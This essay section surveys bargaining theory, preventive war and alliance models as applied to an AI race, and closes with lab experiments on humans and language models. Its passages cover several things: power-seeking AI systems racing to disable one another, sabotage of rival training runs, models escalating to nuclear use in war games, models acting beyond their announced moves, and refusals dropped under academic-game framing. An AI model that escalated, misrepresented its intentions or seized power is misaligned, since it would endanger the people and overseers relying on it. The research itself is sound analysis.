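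Eisenhower's letter shows that a cautious leader of the stronger power could seriously consider preventive war. It is somewhat reassuring that he decided against it, but we can infer little from one decision about how often other leaders would make the same choice. States also have a long record of smaller preventive attacks. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND lists ways to attack a rival's AI project, including missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination. States have already used or considered nearly all of these against other countries' nuclear programmes.

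### How much power a lead in AI would bring

People usually measure a lead in AI in months or benchmark points, but Powell's condition concerns the change in a side's chance of winning a war. If the whole field had sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic has, a six-month lead would now represent about as much progress as a one-year lead used to. But a government would still not know whether such a lead raised its rival's chance of victory by two percentage points or forty.

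Fearon thinks the answer is very few, at least between nuclear powers. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines broadly enough to include superintelligence, is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To escape that threat, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence.

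A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. If, for example, there were 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work would be about 37 percent.

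The defender could make the attack harder by adding decoys and disconnecting its nuclear command systems from outside networks. It could also choose between plans by tossing a coin, and no AI system could predict the result without information it would have no way to get.

A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. A state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's country or hide them on the seabed. Fearon notes that Russia has worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

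If Fearon is right, even an enormous economic lead would not let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. In Powell's terms, AI would change D very little, and d would stay very large. A nuclear war would presumably destroy more than half of what the two sides were fighting over, in which case no shift in power would make it worth starting.

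I find this persuasive for the United States and China, with a few qualifications. Fearon admits he has no answer if AI can brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, although he thinks this ability would create problems well beyond the nuclear balance. He also accepts that AI might make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed. He doubts this would tempt a leader to plan an attack in peacetime, but it could make each side more afraid of the other during a crisis. States would also build more weapons to restore their ability to retaliate, which would create other dangers.

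A lead in AI could matter more in a conventional war. Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He expects the same technology to favour the defender once several states have it, because attackers have to expose themselves as they cross ground. He also suggests that if each side had broken into the other's military networks, neither would trust its own systems enough to start a complicated operation. But a side that could break into its rival's networks and keep the rival out of its own might gain a large advantage for a while.

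More importantly, the argument applies only to actors that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, which excludes AI companies and most states. An AI system with goals of its own might have no comparable way to retaliate, so its rivals could gain a lot by attacking before it grew stronger. Fearon says he has no considered view on the danger from AI systems that act for themselves. His chapter is therefore good evidence about nuclear states armed with AI, but much weaker evidence about the other actors in a multipolar AI world.

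### What leaders expect

Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AI progress matter more for peace than the actual rate of progress. Leaders will act on what they believe, even if they are wrong. In 2025, he did not expect AGI before the 2030s, which looks late given progress since then. He also thought that economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to make wide use of it. If so, power would shift more slowly than the models improve, and rivals would have time to respond.

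Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that power would shift gradually. He expects AI to improve in many small steps and to become very powerful in some fields long before others. Factories still have to make the weapons an AI system designs, and scientists still have to test its discoveries. On this view, there would never be a single moment when one country could dominate the rest.

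That is reassuring if B can use the intervening time to catch up, but less so if B expects to fall further behind at every step, since a series of small shifts can also lead to war. The risk depends mainly on how far power will eventually move and whether a rival can later win it back.

Mueller's co-authors Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a quick and open race might be more stable. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous, because competitors cut corners and a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike first.

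Both may be right about part of the problem. A faster shift gives B more reason to attack but less time to do so. If A's advantage arrived before B could notice and respond, there would be no preventive war, but nothing would stop A from abusing its advantage.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the fear of falling behind to keep the peace. They describe a standoff that they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Mazarr explains, they expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to dominate the world through AI, perhaps by secretly spoiling a training run or physically damaging the data centre. A state that expected this would have little reason to try.

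This is a clever response to the commitment problem. A can't guarantee how it will behave once it is much stronger, but it can refrain from becoming so, and B may be able to check that it does. If the threat works, power doesn't shift and nobody has to attack.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) evaluated the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr has since summarised their criticisms. They doubt that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also see no obvious point at which to attack, and think neither side is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. A state that moved fast enough might become able to prevent an attack before its rival launched one. Each side would also be watching the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding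 could easily start a conflict.

Mazarr adds that the comparison with nuclear weapons is backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could safely strike first, whereas this proposal requires both sides to be ready to strike first at any time.

The objection about hundreds of targets seems weaker against covert sabotage, since B may not need to destroy every data centre to spoil one important training run. But that might only delay A. In the example where war destroys 20 percent, delaying A's rise by one period increases the most B can get by waiting from 4.96 to 5.46. The delay is therefore worth no more than 0.5, or 5 percent of the whole stream, and B would have to subtract its losses from any retaliation. B might also have to keep attacking, because sabotage that A mistakes for an accident would not deter A from trying again.

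The threat may also fail to prevent the sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. That result follows from the choice of game, so it is not independent evidence that the two countries would behave this way. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes shared dangers, such as misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous systems to others.

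If sustained sabotage counts as war, a world like Root's would not be at peace. Sabotage could easily coexist with nuclear deterrence, because neither government would be likely to risk its cities over a ruined training run. Fearon's argument makes open war between nuclear powers look unlikely, but it gives much less reason to expect them to leave each other's AI projects alone.

### How likely a preventive attack is

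Researchers disagree widely about how likely the race for advanced AI is to cause preventive war. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are among those who think it most likely, while Zachary Burdette and his RAND colleagues think it least likely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three ways the race might lead to preventive war. They conclude that the probability is low in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

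The state that already has AGI may have a better chance of winning and less to lose from retaliation, even though the state without it has more to fear. Eisenhower was in a somewhat similar position in 1953, when he led the stronger power and its rival was catching up.

Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The newsletter Import AI quotes its four main variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The shift and the cost correspond to D and d in Powell's model. Powell assumes that war settles the dispute permanently, so his model leaves out the possibility that an attack only delays the rival. That possibility is a good reason to expect fewer preventive attacks on AI than his condition alone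 suggests.

The study finds that the danger is greatest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. Import AI concludes from this that researchers who convince governments that AI will be extremely powerful may make an attack more likely, even though keeping governments ignorant would hardly be sensible.

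Mazarr wrote that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking about a sudden strategic defeat, but at least one prominent American analyst wants the government to plan for one. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security under President Obama. Stokes wants American agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need to strike data centres that train or run Chinese AGI, according to the Chinese outlet 看看新闻 (*人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了*, 2026). *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires* quotes his warning that such strikes would be the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

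Military planners prepare for many wars that never happen, so the report is weak evidence that an attack is coming. But Chinese officials can read it too, and the Chinese coverage treated it as proof of hostile intent, with a headline attributing such talk to American desperation. Even a plan meant only for emergencies could give China a reason to hide its data centres or prepare to strike first.

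### Reassuring a rival

A could also try to convince B that it will not abuse its future strength, and it may not have to promise very much. In the example where war destroys 20 percent, B gets 5.6 by fighting and at most 4.96 by waiting. To make waiting as good as fighting, A would have to limit its claim next period to about 4.89, roughly an eighth less than the 5.6 its strength would let it take. B could believe the promise if A would lose more by breaking it than the 0.71 it would gain.

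One way to make such a promise believable, according to *Demonstrating Restraint*, is *tying hands*, which means arranging to be worse off if one breaks it. An American president could publicly promise to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, in the hope that voters and foreign governments would punish anyone who broke the promise.

However, the penalty for breaking the promise has to be large compared with what the United States could gain later, which the paper calls the *power shift problem*. If A were certain to win a war next period, it could claim 8 instead of 5.6, and the penalty would have to exceed 3.11, more than four times as much as before. If AI also made the country far richer, a fine that seemed huge today might hardly matter. Voters might be glad that their leader had broken the promise, and foreign governments could punish the United States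 only if they still had the power to do so.

Intentions can also change, which the paper calls the *type shift problem*. B may believe that A's present leaders want peace, but others may replace them, or they may want something different once they have a chance to dominate everyone else. No government has ever had a decisive strategic advantage of the kind AI might bring, so past restraint is weak evidence of how a government would use one.

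A could try to remove the choice altogether. The paper uses the term *foreclosure guarantees* for steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten other countries' survival. AI enforcers like those *Freeing Thucydides* proposes would be an extreme example. More modest steps could include instructing AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty and building hardware that prevents the models from having certain abilities. B would have to be able to check these measures and be confident that A couldn't undo them later.

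*Demonstrating Restraint* accepts that reassurance would be very difficult if everyone knew that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. It is more hopeful about realistic cases, in which a rival would be unsure whether such an advantage was possible, whether the United States would get it, and whether it would use it to threaten others. A rival that was 90 percent sure of each of these, given the ones before it, would be only 73 percent sure of all three.

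Reassurance works much better when war is more destructive. In the example where war destroys 20 percent, B could get as much as 7.84 by waiting if A never became a greater threat. B should therefore attack only if it is more than 78 percent sure of the bad outcome, so at 73 percent it waits. A little reassurance could keep a rival close to that threshold from attacking. But if war destroyed only 2 percent, B should attack if it were more than 14 percent sure. Even if B were only 60 percent sure of each of the three things, the combined chance would be 22 percent, and it would attack.

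The United States could make these promises out of self-interest, since it would also suffer in a preventive war. The paper notes that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable rather than to maximize its chance of winning a nuclear war.

### Making a lead less dangerous

Other proposals would reduce what a state could gain from a lead, so its rivals would have less to fear. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop counters to new AI weapons as rivals develop them. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. If it worked, D would be smaller, because a rival that reached AGI first would gain less military advantage from it.

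Mazarr proposes something similar, which he calls "resilient equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather more intelligence about foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and protect its society against AI-assisted terrorism and accidents as well as attacks by other states.

Protection has limits. Mueller notes that governments have to pay for most defences in advance, and that a rival can choose to attack whatever they leave exposed. Some attacks on AI projects may also require so few resources that a rival would try them even with little chance of success.

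Protecting AI projects also conflicts with making them easy to monitor. Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about China's AI programme, but also suggests hiding and dispersing parts of America's own. If China did the same, each side would know less about how quickly the other was advancing. Protection would also weaken the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on, which works only if AI projects remain visible and vulnerable.

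Which policy is better depends on how much power a lead in AI would bring. If Fearon is right, a nuclear state can safely let a rival protect its data centres, because the nuclear state will still be able to deter an attack. But if a lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, the nuclear state would have no way to stop its rival's project once it was protected, and might attack before the defences were ready.

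## Bargaining among more than two actors

Informed rivals are guaranteed to be able to find a deal only when there are two of them. With two sides, only one war is possible, and each side compares any offer with what it expects from that war. With three, each side has two possible opponents, can join a war between the others, and can combine with one rival against the other. Wars involving more than two countries are common. In *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, Jackson and Nei (2014) find that they made up 40 percent of the wars with over 1,000 casualties between 1823 and 2003.

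### When no offer satisfies everybody

In *More dangerous than dyads* (that is, pairs of states), Gallop (2016) shows that three states may have no settlement that they all prefer to war, even if they know everything about each other and always keep their promises. In the model, the states disagree about a policy, represented as a point on a line. Each state has a favourite point, a military strength and a loss it would suffer from fighting, and it is worse off the further the policy is from its favourite point. In a war between two states, each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength, and the winner sets the policy at its favourite point. Each state can accept an offer or attack one of the others. If only two fight, the third can join the war on its own behalf or stay out. Gallop gives peace the best chance by assuming that the states receive an offer that would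 prevent war if one exists.

In one of Gallop's examples, the favourite points of A, B and C are 0, 0.1 and 1. B is three times as strong as A or C. War lowers the payoffs of A and C by 0.1 each and B's by 0.5.

C could attack A at even odds, which would leave the policy an average of 0.5 away from C's favourite. Once the cost of war is included, C prefers to attack if the policy is below 0.4. A could attack B and would probably lose, but losing would matter little to A because B wants almost the same policy. If C stayed out, A would prefer this war to any policy above 0.175. But C would join, which raises that threshold to 0.36. This is still below 0.4, so either A or C attacks whatever the policy is.

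When there are only two states, both compare the offer with the same war, so both accept any policy close enough to that war's average result. Here A and C compare the offer with different wars, so there may be no policy that both would accept.

Oddly, A attacks its most like-minded rival, hoping that one of the two will then decide the policy instead of C. This makes sense only because, in the model, the winner of any war sets the policy for everyone, including states that didn't fight. That assumption is hard to believe if those states still have armies. Gallop's result is best read as a proof that the two-party guarantee can fail. It is weak evidence of how often the guarantee fails, because the share of cases that end in war depends on which combinations of preferences, strengths and costs one tries. Gallop tried 6,888,000 combinations, and 75,051 of them, or about 1.1 percent, ended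 in war. War was more common when the states wanted very different things, and less common when their strengths were unequal.

About 15 percent of disputes in which states threatened or used force became wars when there were more than two participants, compared with 2 percent when there were two. But serious disputes probably attract more participants, so the number of participants alone may not explain the difference.

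A third state can also keep the peace. Suppose A, B and C are equally strong, their preferred outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1 are 0, 0.5 and 1, and war would reduce their payoffs by 0.125, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. If C stayed out of a war between A and B, A would accept nothing above 0.375 and C nothing below 0.4, so no deal would satisfy both. But C would join the war, and that threat raises A's limit to 0.625, which makes a deal possible. Gallop thinks the United States protects Taiwan in this way.

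Ignorance may also prevent war. Even if no offer would satisfy all three, a state might hold back because it overestimated the moderates' strength. AI systems that revealed everyone's strength would remove this protection.

### Coalitions that never settle

In Gallop's model, states fight mainly for themselves, so three states that only want to divide some goods can always do so peacefully. This guarantee no longer holds if two of them can combine to take the third's goods.

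Suppose A, B and C want to divide $100, and any two of them are certain to overpower the third. They start with an even split. A and B then take C's share and have $50 each. C, which now has nothing, offers A $60 to change sides and keeps $40. B is left with nothing, so it offers C $50 to abandon A, and so on.

No division can prevent this. A and B can gain by taking the rest unless they already have the whole $100 between them, and the same is true of A and C, and of B and C. These three requirements add up to $300 and count each party's share twice, so the shares would have to total at least $150, but there is only $100. Game theorists call the set of divisions that no group can improve on by acting alone the *core*, and in a game like this the core is empty.

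The even split becomes stable if fighting is costly enough. If each attacker loses $20, as in Fearon's example, two attackers would end up with $60 between them, less than the $66.67 they already have. But if machines cut the cost to $2 each, they would end up with $96, and every division would be unstable again. For the even split to be stable, war has to cost the two attackers at least a third of the prize, whereas between two informed sides any cost leaves room for a deal. With five equal powers, any three of which can defeat the other two, the three attackers would have to lose at least 40 percent of the prize.

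Ray (2010), in *Multiple Threats to Peace*, finds a similar problem inside a single society, even when everyone is fully informed and can commit to payments. Payments could prevent any single rebellion, but there may be no set of payments that prevents every possible rebellion. If the prize is divisible, such as oil revenue, small groups are the hardest to satisfy, because each member stands to gain a lot and so fights hard. In one version of the model, where fighting destroys none of the prize, a group with a tenth of the population can expect about 16 percent of the prize, net of its effort, from fighting everyone else, so ten such groups would together demand more than 150 percent.

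A and B could end the cycle by binding themselves to reject C's offers. That would be stable but leave C with nothing, so each party would want to sign with another before the other two signed with each other. This could produce the same haste as Kokotajlo's commitment races. An even split could last if all three instead promised to defend whichever of them was attacked. AI agents able to bind themselves could make either agreement, but the first is easier because only two parties have to agree.

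C may be safer if A and B can't make binding promises to each other. Once C is gone, B has to face A alone, and if A is even slightly stronger, B will have helped to destroy its only possible ally. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin, 2024) describes a similar argument by the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner. If three powers are about equal and A tries to seize B's resources, C has to help B, because C could never match A if A succeeded. A can foresee this, so it doesn't attack. Motin replies that if two powers combine, the third has no possible ally left, so any cooperation between two of them threatens the other. Binding promises would make that threat worse, since the third power could no longer hope for the allies to turn on each other.

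### Who pays to punish an attacker

A promise to defend everybody can also fail because each power is tempted to let others do the fighting. Suppose one power attacks another, and ten others could punish the attacker. Each one that joins in loses 2 and raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. Success would be worth 10 to each of the ten, because it would deter future attacks. Joining therefore brings a power an expected gain of 1, which is less than the 2 it loses, so it prefers to stay out, even though the other nine would gain a combined 9 if it joined. If all ten stay out, nobody punishes the attacker, although each would be better off by 8 if they all joined.

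For a similar reason, Jackson and Nei doubt that collective security explains the relative peace since 1945. Collective security works only if countries expect each other to refuse a share of the spoils and to punish the aggressor, yet several small wars have brought no worldwide response.

Conditional commitments could solve the problem in principle. If each of the ten powers had bound itself to join only if all the others did, a power that refused would lose the full 8. But the scheme would fail if even one power refused anyway or made a promise the others couldn't verify. Verification also becomes harder as the number of powers grows, because ten powers form 45 pairs. And after a covert cyberattack, a victim with nine rivals may not know which one to punish.

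Motin sees some of these difficulties in nuclear arms control, where American officials have wanted agreements with Russia to include China. Three powers have more interests to reconcile than two, and it is harder to make them all comply. Each may also want enough weapons to fight one rival and still deter the other.

Reputation does more to discourage cheating when there are more than two powers. A power that cheats one partner gives all the others a reason to distrust it, and it may lose their trade as well. With only two powers, there would be no other partners to lose. But a power has little reason to care about its reputation if it expects to dominate all the others soon.

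### Alliances with and without trade

Jackson and Nei ask whether any pattern of alliances could keep a whole system of countries at peace. In their model, a country can attack together with any of its allies, and the target's remaining allies defend it. The attackers win if they are stronger by a certain factor, which is above 1 if defenders have the advantage and below 1 if attackers do. A network of alliances is *war-stable* if it meets three conditions:

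- no country is open to a successful attack;
- no two countries could make such an attack possible by forming a new alliance;
- every alliance is necessary, in the sense that either partner would be open to attack without it.

The last condition reflects the assumption that alliances cost something to maintain, so countries drop any they don't need.

With three or more countries, no network that contains any alliances is war-stable. Suppose A needs its alliance with B because C and C's allies could otherwise defeat it. B cannot already be allied with C, because C could then have recruited B and defeated A. So C offers B an alliance and a share of the spoils, B changes sides, and A loses. In the same way, an enemy can recruit any ally that a country needs. A world with no alliances is war-stable only if even the weakest country could hold off the two strongest.

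The theorem holds for any distribution of military strength, so giving nuclear weapons to some countries does not change the result. But it assumes that conquest is worthwhile whenever it succeeds and that the countries never bargain. It shows that alliances alone can't guarantee peace, but it doesn't show that war must follow.

Trade changes the result in two ways. Countries keep alliances they don't need for defence because they profit from the trade, so each has more potential defenders. They also lose trade if they destroy a partner. Suppose every country does best with ten partners, and conquering a partner would never gain an attacker more in spoils than it lost in trade. Peace is then stable if attackers need at least 1.22 times the defenders' strength to win. With three partners each, that factor rises to 2. It is always above 1, so this guarantee would not cover a world in which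 AI gave attackers the advantage.

The historical record broadly fits the model:

| Measure | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances per country | 2.5 (1816–1950) | 10.5 (1951–2003) |
| Chance that an alliance still exists five years later | 70% (1816–1950) | 95% (1950–2003) |
| Wars per year for every 100,000 pairs of countries | 56 (1820–1959) | 5 (1960–2000) |
| Wars per year for every 1,000 countries | 12 (1820–1959) | 4 (1960–2000) |

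The fall in wars per pair of countries looks steeper than the fall per country partly because there are now many more countries, and most pairs of them could not realistically fight each other. The timing also fits poorly with the idea that growing trade made war rarer. World exports were about 12 percent of output in 1913, just before the First World War, and did not return to that level until about 1973, when wars had already become much rarer. Jackson and Nei instead emphasise the number of trading partners. Pacific Standard's *War and Peace … and International Trade* puts this at about three per country in 1870 and between 17 and 34 more recently, depending on the definition.

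Jackson and Nei found that from 1950 to 2000, each additional trading partner was associated with about 8 percent lower odds that a country was at war. The estimate was only weakly statistically significant, and was no longer significant when they controlled for lasting differences between countries. They acknowledge that nuclear weapons, wealth and democracy also changed over the same period.

In *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?*, Choi (2024) later tested a related theory, that a country is less likely to attack if it trades heavily with its target's allies. Choi found no effect on war. The effect of trade between the two rivals themselves is a separate question.

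### Whether two great powers are safer than several

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how many great powers are safest. Kenneth Waltz thought two were safer than several. Two powers watch each other closely, so neither is likely to misjudge who will oppose it, and neither needs its allies so badly that they can drag it into a war. In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), Deutsch and Singer argued that several were safer. A government with several rivals can give each only part of its attention, so it is less likely to become obsessed with one. This argument may not apply to AI powers, which could assign a separate team of agents to watch each rival.

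The two camps also used a broad idea of stability. Deutsch and Singer counted a system as stable if it kept its essential features, no nation came to dominate, most members survived and no large war occurred. A system can meet some of these conditions but not others. Great powers might, for instance, preserve their number by fighting any state that threatened to dominate.

Motin considers only *central wars*, intense wars that involve most of the great powers and could threaten the survival of at least one. Systems with two great powers had a central war about every 35 years, and systems with more than three had one every 39 years. In a larger dataset the gap was wider, at 31 and 85 years. Systems with exactly three had central wars most often, one every 19 years.

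Motin's definition makes larger systems look safer than they are. A war between two great powers counts when there are three, because it involves most of the system, but not when there are five. The figure for three powers also comes from nine wars in three ancient systems, one in the eastern Mediterranean and two in China, so it is weak evidence about states with nuclear weapons. The pattern of those wars may be more informative than their frequency. The second-strongest power started seven of the nine, and the weakest started none. The two weaker powers usually opposed the strongest, but when one power began to collapse, the others rushed to seize its territory.

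### Whether several AI powers would stay several

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether several AI systems that seek power for themselves would survive long enough to form a lasting multipolar world. In their simplest model, the first system to become capable enough tries to disable the second permanently, while the second prepares a permanent defence. The first wins if its attack takes less time than its lead plus the time the second needs to defend itself. If an attack takes 30 days, the lead is 15 days and a defence takes 3 days, the second system is ready after 18 days and survives. If an attack takes 6 days and the lead is 60 days, the first system disables the second before it can begin its defence. The time the systems take to become capable doesn't affect the outcome if it is the same for all of them.

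They tentatively expect a single winner in this simple race. A cyberattacker with few resources has an advantage because it needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed. Heavy investment could shift the advantage to the defender, who may then be able to find nearly all the weaknesses.

Having more competitors makes it more likely that several survive, because a would-be ruler has to defeat all of them. A system with an independent 90 percent chance against each of five rivals would have only a 59 percent chance of defeating all five. Each system also has more potential attackers, which makes defence more attractive. Uncertainty about who is ahead has the same effect, since a system that may be behind risks destruction if it spends its time preparing an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would like to make failed attacks more damaging to the attacker and defences quicker.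 They are less sure about encouraging more AI projects, because that would make it harder for humanity to avoid building such systems at all.

Their model leaves out bargaining because they think hidden strength and commitment problems would hinder a deal. But they accept that the leader might keep a bargain if it stood to gain enough from trade. The model also fits nuclear states poorly, because they can already retaliate and so do not start the race undefended.

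Each AI system in the model defends only itself, but the weaker powers in Motin's cases usually worked against the strongest. AI systems might do the same, and a leader that needed months to prepare an attack could face a coalition before it was ready. If the leader needed only six days, its rivals would have to notice the danger, agree on terms and organise a joint defence in that time.

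## Experiments with people and language models

Wars usually have several causes, so history rarely shows what would have happened without one of them. In a laboratory, researchers can change one cause and keep everything else the same. They have run such experiments with students for years, and more recently with language models, AI systems that produce text and can also act through software tools.

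### People facing a shift in power

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), the political scientist Dustin Tingley modeled preventive war as a game played by 72 students. In each round, player A offered player B a share of $1, and B either accepted it or fought. Fighting cost each player 20 cents, and a lottery then gave one of them the whole dollar in that round and every later one. B had a 70 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first round but only 30 percent from the second round on. Both players knew all of this.

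Tingley varied only the chance that the game would continue after each round, which was 70 percent for half the students and 30 percent for the rest. B's coming weakness matters more if the game is likely to continue. At 70 percent, fighting at once earns B an average of $2.13. If A later takes as much as its strength allows, B can expect at most $1.56 from waiting, even if A gives B the entire first dollar. B should therefore reject every first offer. At 30 percent, fighting earns B an average of only 80 cents, and B should accept any first offer of at least 73 cents.

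Each student played 11 opponents, and then played them all again. The table shows how often B rejected A's first offer.

| First offers | 70% chance of continuing | 30% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 54% | 55% |
| All offers, second time through | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of 70 cents or more, first time | 43% | 24% |
| Offers of 70 cents or more, second time | 61% | 35% |

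With experience, the students behaved more as the theory predicts. The evidence is strong for the generous offers but weaker for all offers together, where the gap of 12 points could more easily be chance. A longer future led to more fighting here, although researchers had mostly found that people cooperate more when they expect to keep dealing with each other. Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas independently ran a different game and also found more fighting when the future was longer.

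The students also fought often when they had no good reason to. In the 30 percent version, neither side had private information, and the future mattered too little for the shift in power to justify a war. Fearon's model predicts no fighting under these conditions, but B still rejected 51 percent of first offers after plenty of practice.

Part of the explanation is that A offered too little, an average of 63 cents when B needed 73. But B also turned down more than a third of the offers of 70 cents or more. Fighting after an offer of 80 cents cost B only about 7 cents on average, so a student who was annoyed or wanted to try the lottery gave up very little. Governments have much stronger reasons to avoid a pointless war, so 51 percent is surely far too high an estimate of how often they would blunder into one. The experiment does show that two people can fail to reach a deal that suits them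 both even when they know everything relevant.

Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, tested private information as well as shifting power. The commitment problem created by shifting power sharply increased conflict, but adding private information to it made no significant difference. If the same is true of AI powers, letting them inspect each other would do less for peace than giving them a way to keep their promises.

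That conclusion needs some caution, because the commitment problem may already have caused so much fighting that secrecy could add little. The comparison doesn't measure how dangerous secrecy is when power is stable. Quek also studied Japan's decisions just before the Pacific War and thought they fitted the laboratory result. This makes the result more believable, but we can't infer from one case how often wars start this way.

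### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries in a war game. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear war. Max Lamparth and colleagues then compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, but the results prompted others to run more elaborate tests.

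In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, each side announced a move and then secretly chose one from a list of 30, which ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight moves that involved a concession. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

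The rules account for much of these alarming numbers. On each turn, the side with the more extreme move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a side that gained enough won outright. A threat to destroy the enemy's cities counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so both sides had a reason to use one early. The instructions also encouraged extreme moves. One scenario included a warning that failing to strike first meant certain destruction, and in another, whichever side held more territory at the deadline got all of a disputed resource.

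Fighting wore down both armies, but only all-out nuclear war could destroy any of what the sides were competing for, so there were almost no deals that both sides would have preferred to fighting. The games are therefore weak evidence about what models would do if they could split something valuable instead of fighting over it.

The rules did not make escalation inevitable, though. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a scenario about alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline but in all of its games with one. Payne points out that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios might have contributed. Even so, the restraint a model shows in one test may not carry over to another.

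The announcements were also unreliable when they mattered most. Claude Sonnet 4 did roughly what it had announced in 84 percent of its low-level moves, but in its more serious moves it went further than it had announced 60 to 70 percent of the time. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adapt to it. Fearon's doubts about unsupported claims of strength and resolve seem to apply to these models too.

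Jensen and colleagues removed some of the pressure to escalate. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions about 151 nuclear policy scenarios written by international relations experts, which produced about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, though they threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent of answers.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and it used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games in Payne's study. Those games lasted about 16 turns on average, giving the model many chances to escalate, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable. A 2 percent chance on each turn would add up to about 28 percent over a game of that length. The longer format could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

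A multiple-choice test can also hide a model's willingness to compromise. Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of questions, adding "None of the above" to the original options of "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" so that a model could propose something else. On arms control, the models chose the new option in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some apparent refusals to cooperate came from the format of the question.

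Many answers were unstable. When the researchers asked a model the same question about a crisis five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the questions. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Models chose nuclear threats or strikes in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea but only 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for one model and about 4 for two others.

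The language a model reasons in and the framing of the question can also change its answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models a crisis in which only their side had nuclear weapons and a launch guaranteed victory. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. It is hard to say that a model has a settled attitude to nuclear war if its recommendation can depend on the language it reasons in. This instability is itself dangerous if governments consult such models in a crisis, because an official could get different advice by rewording the question.

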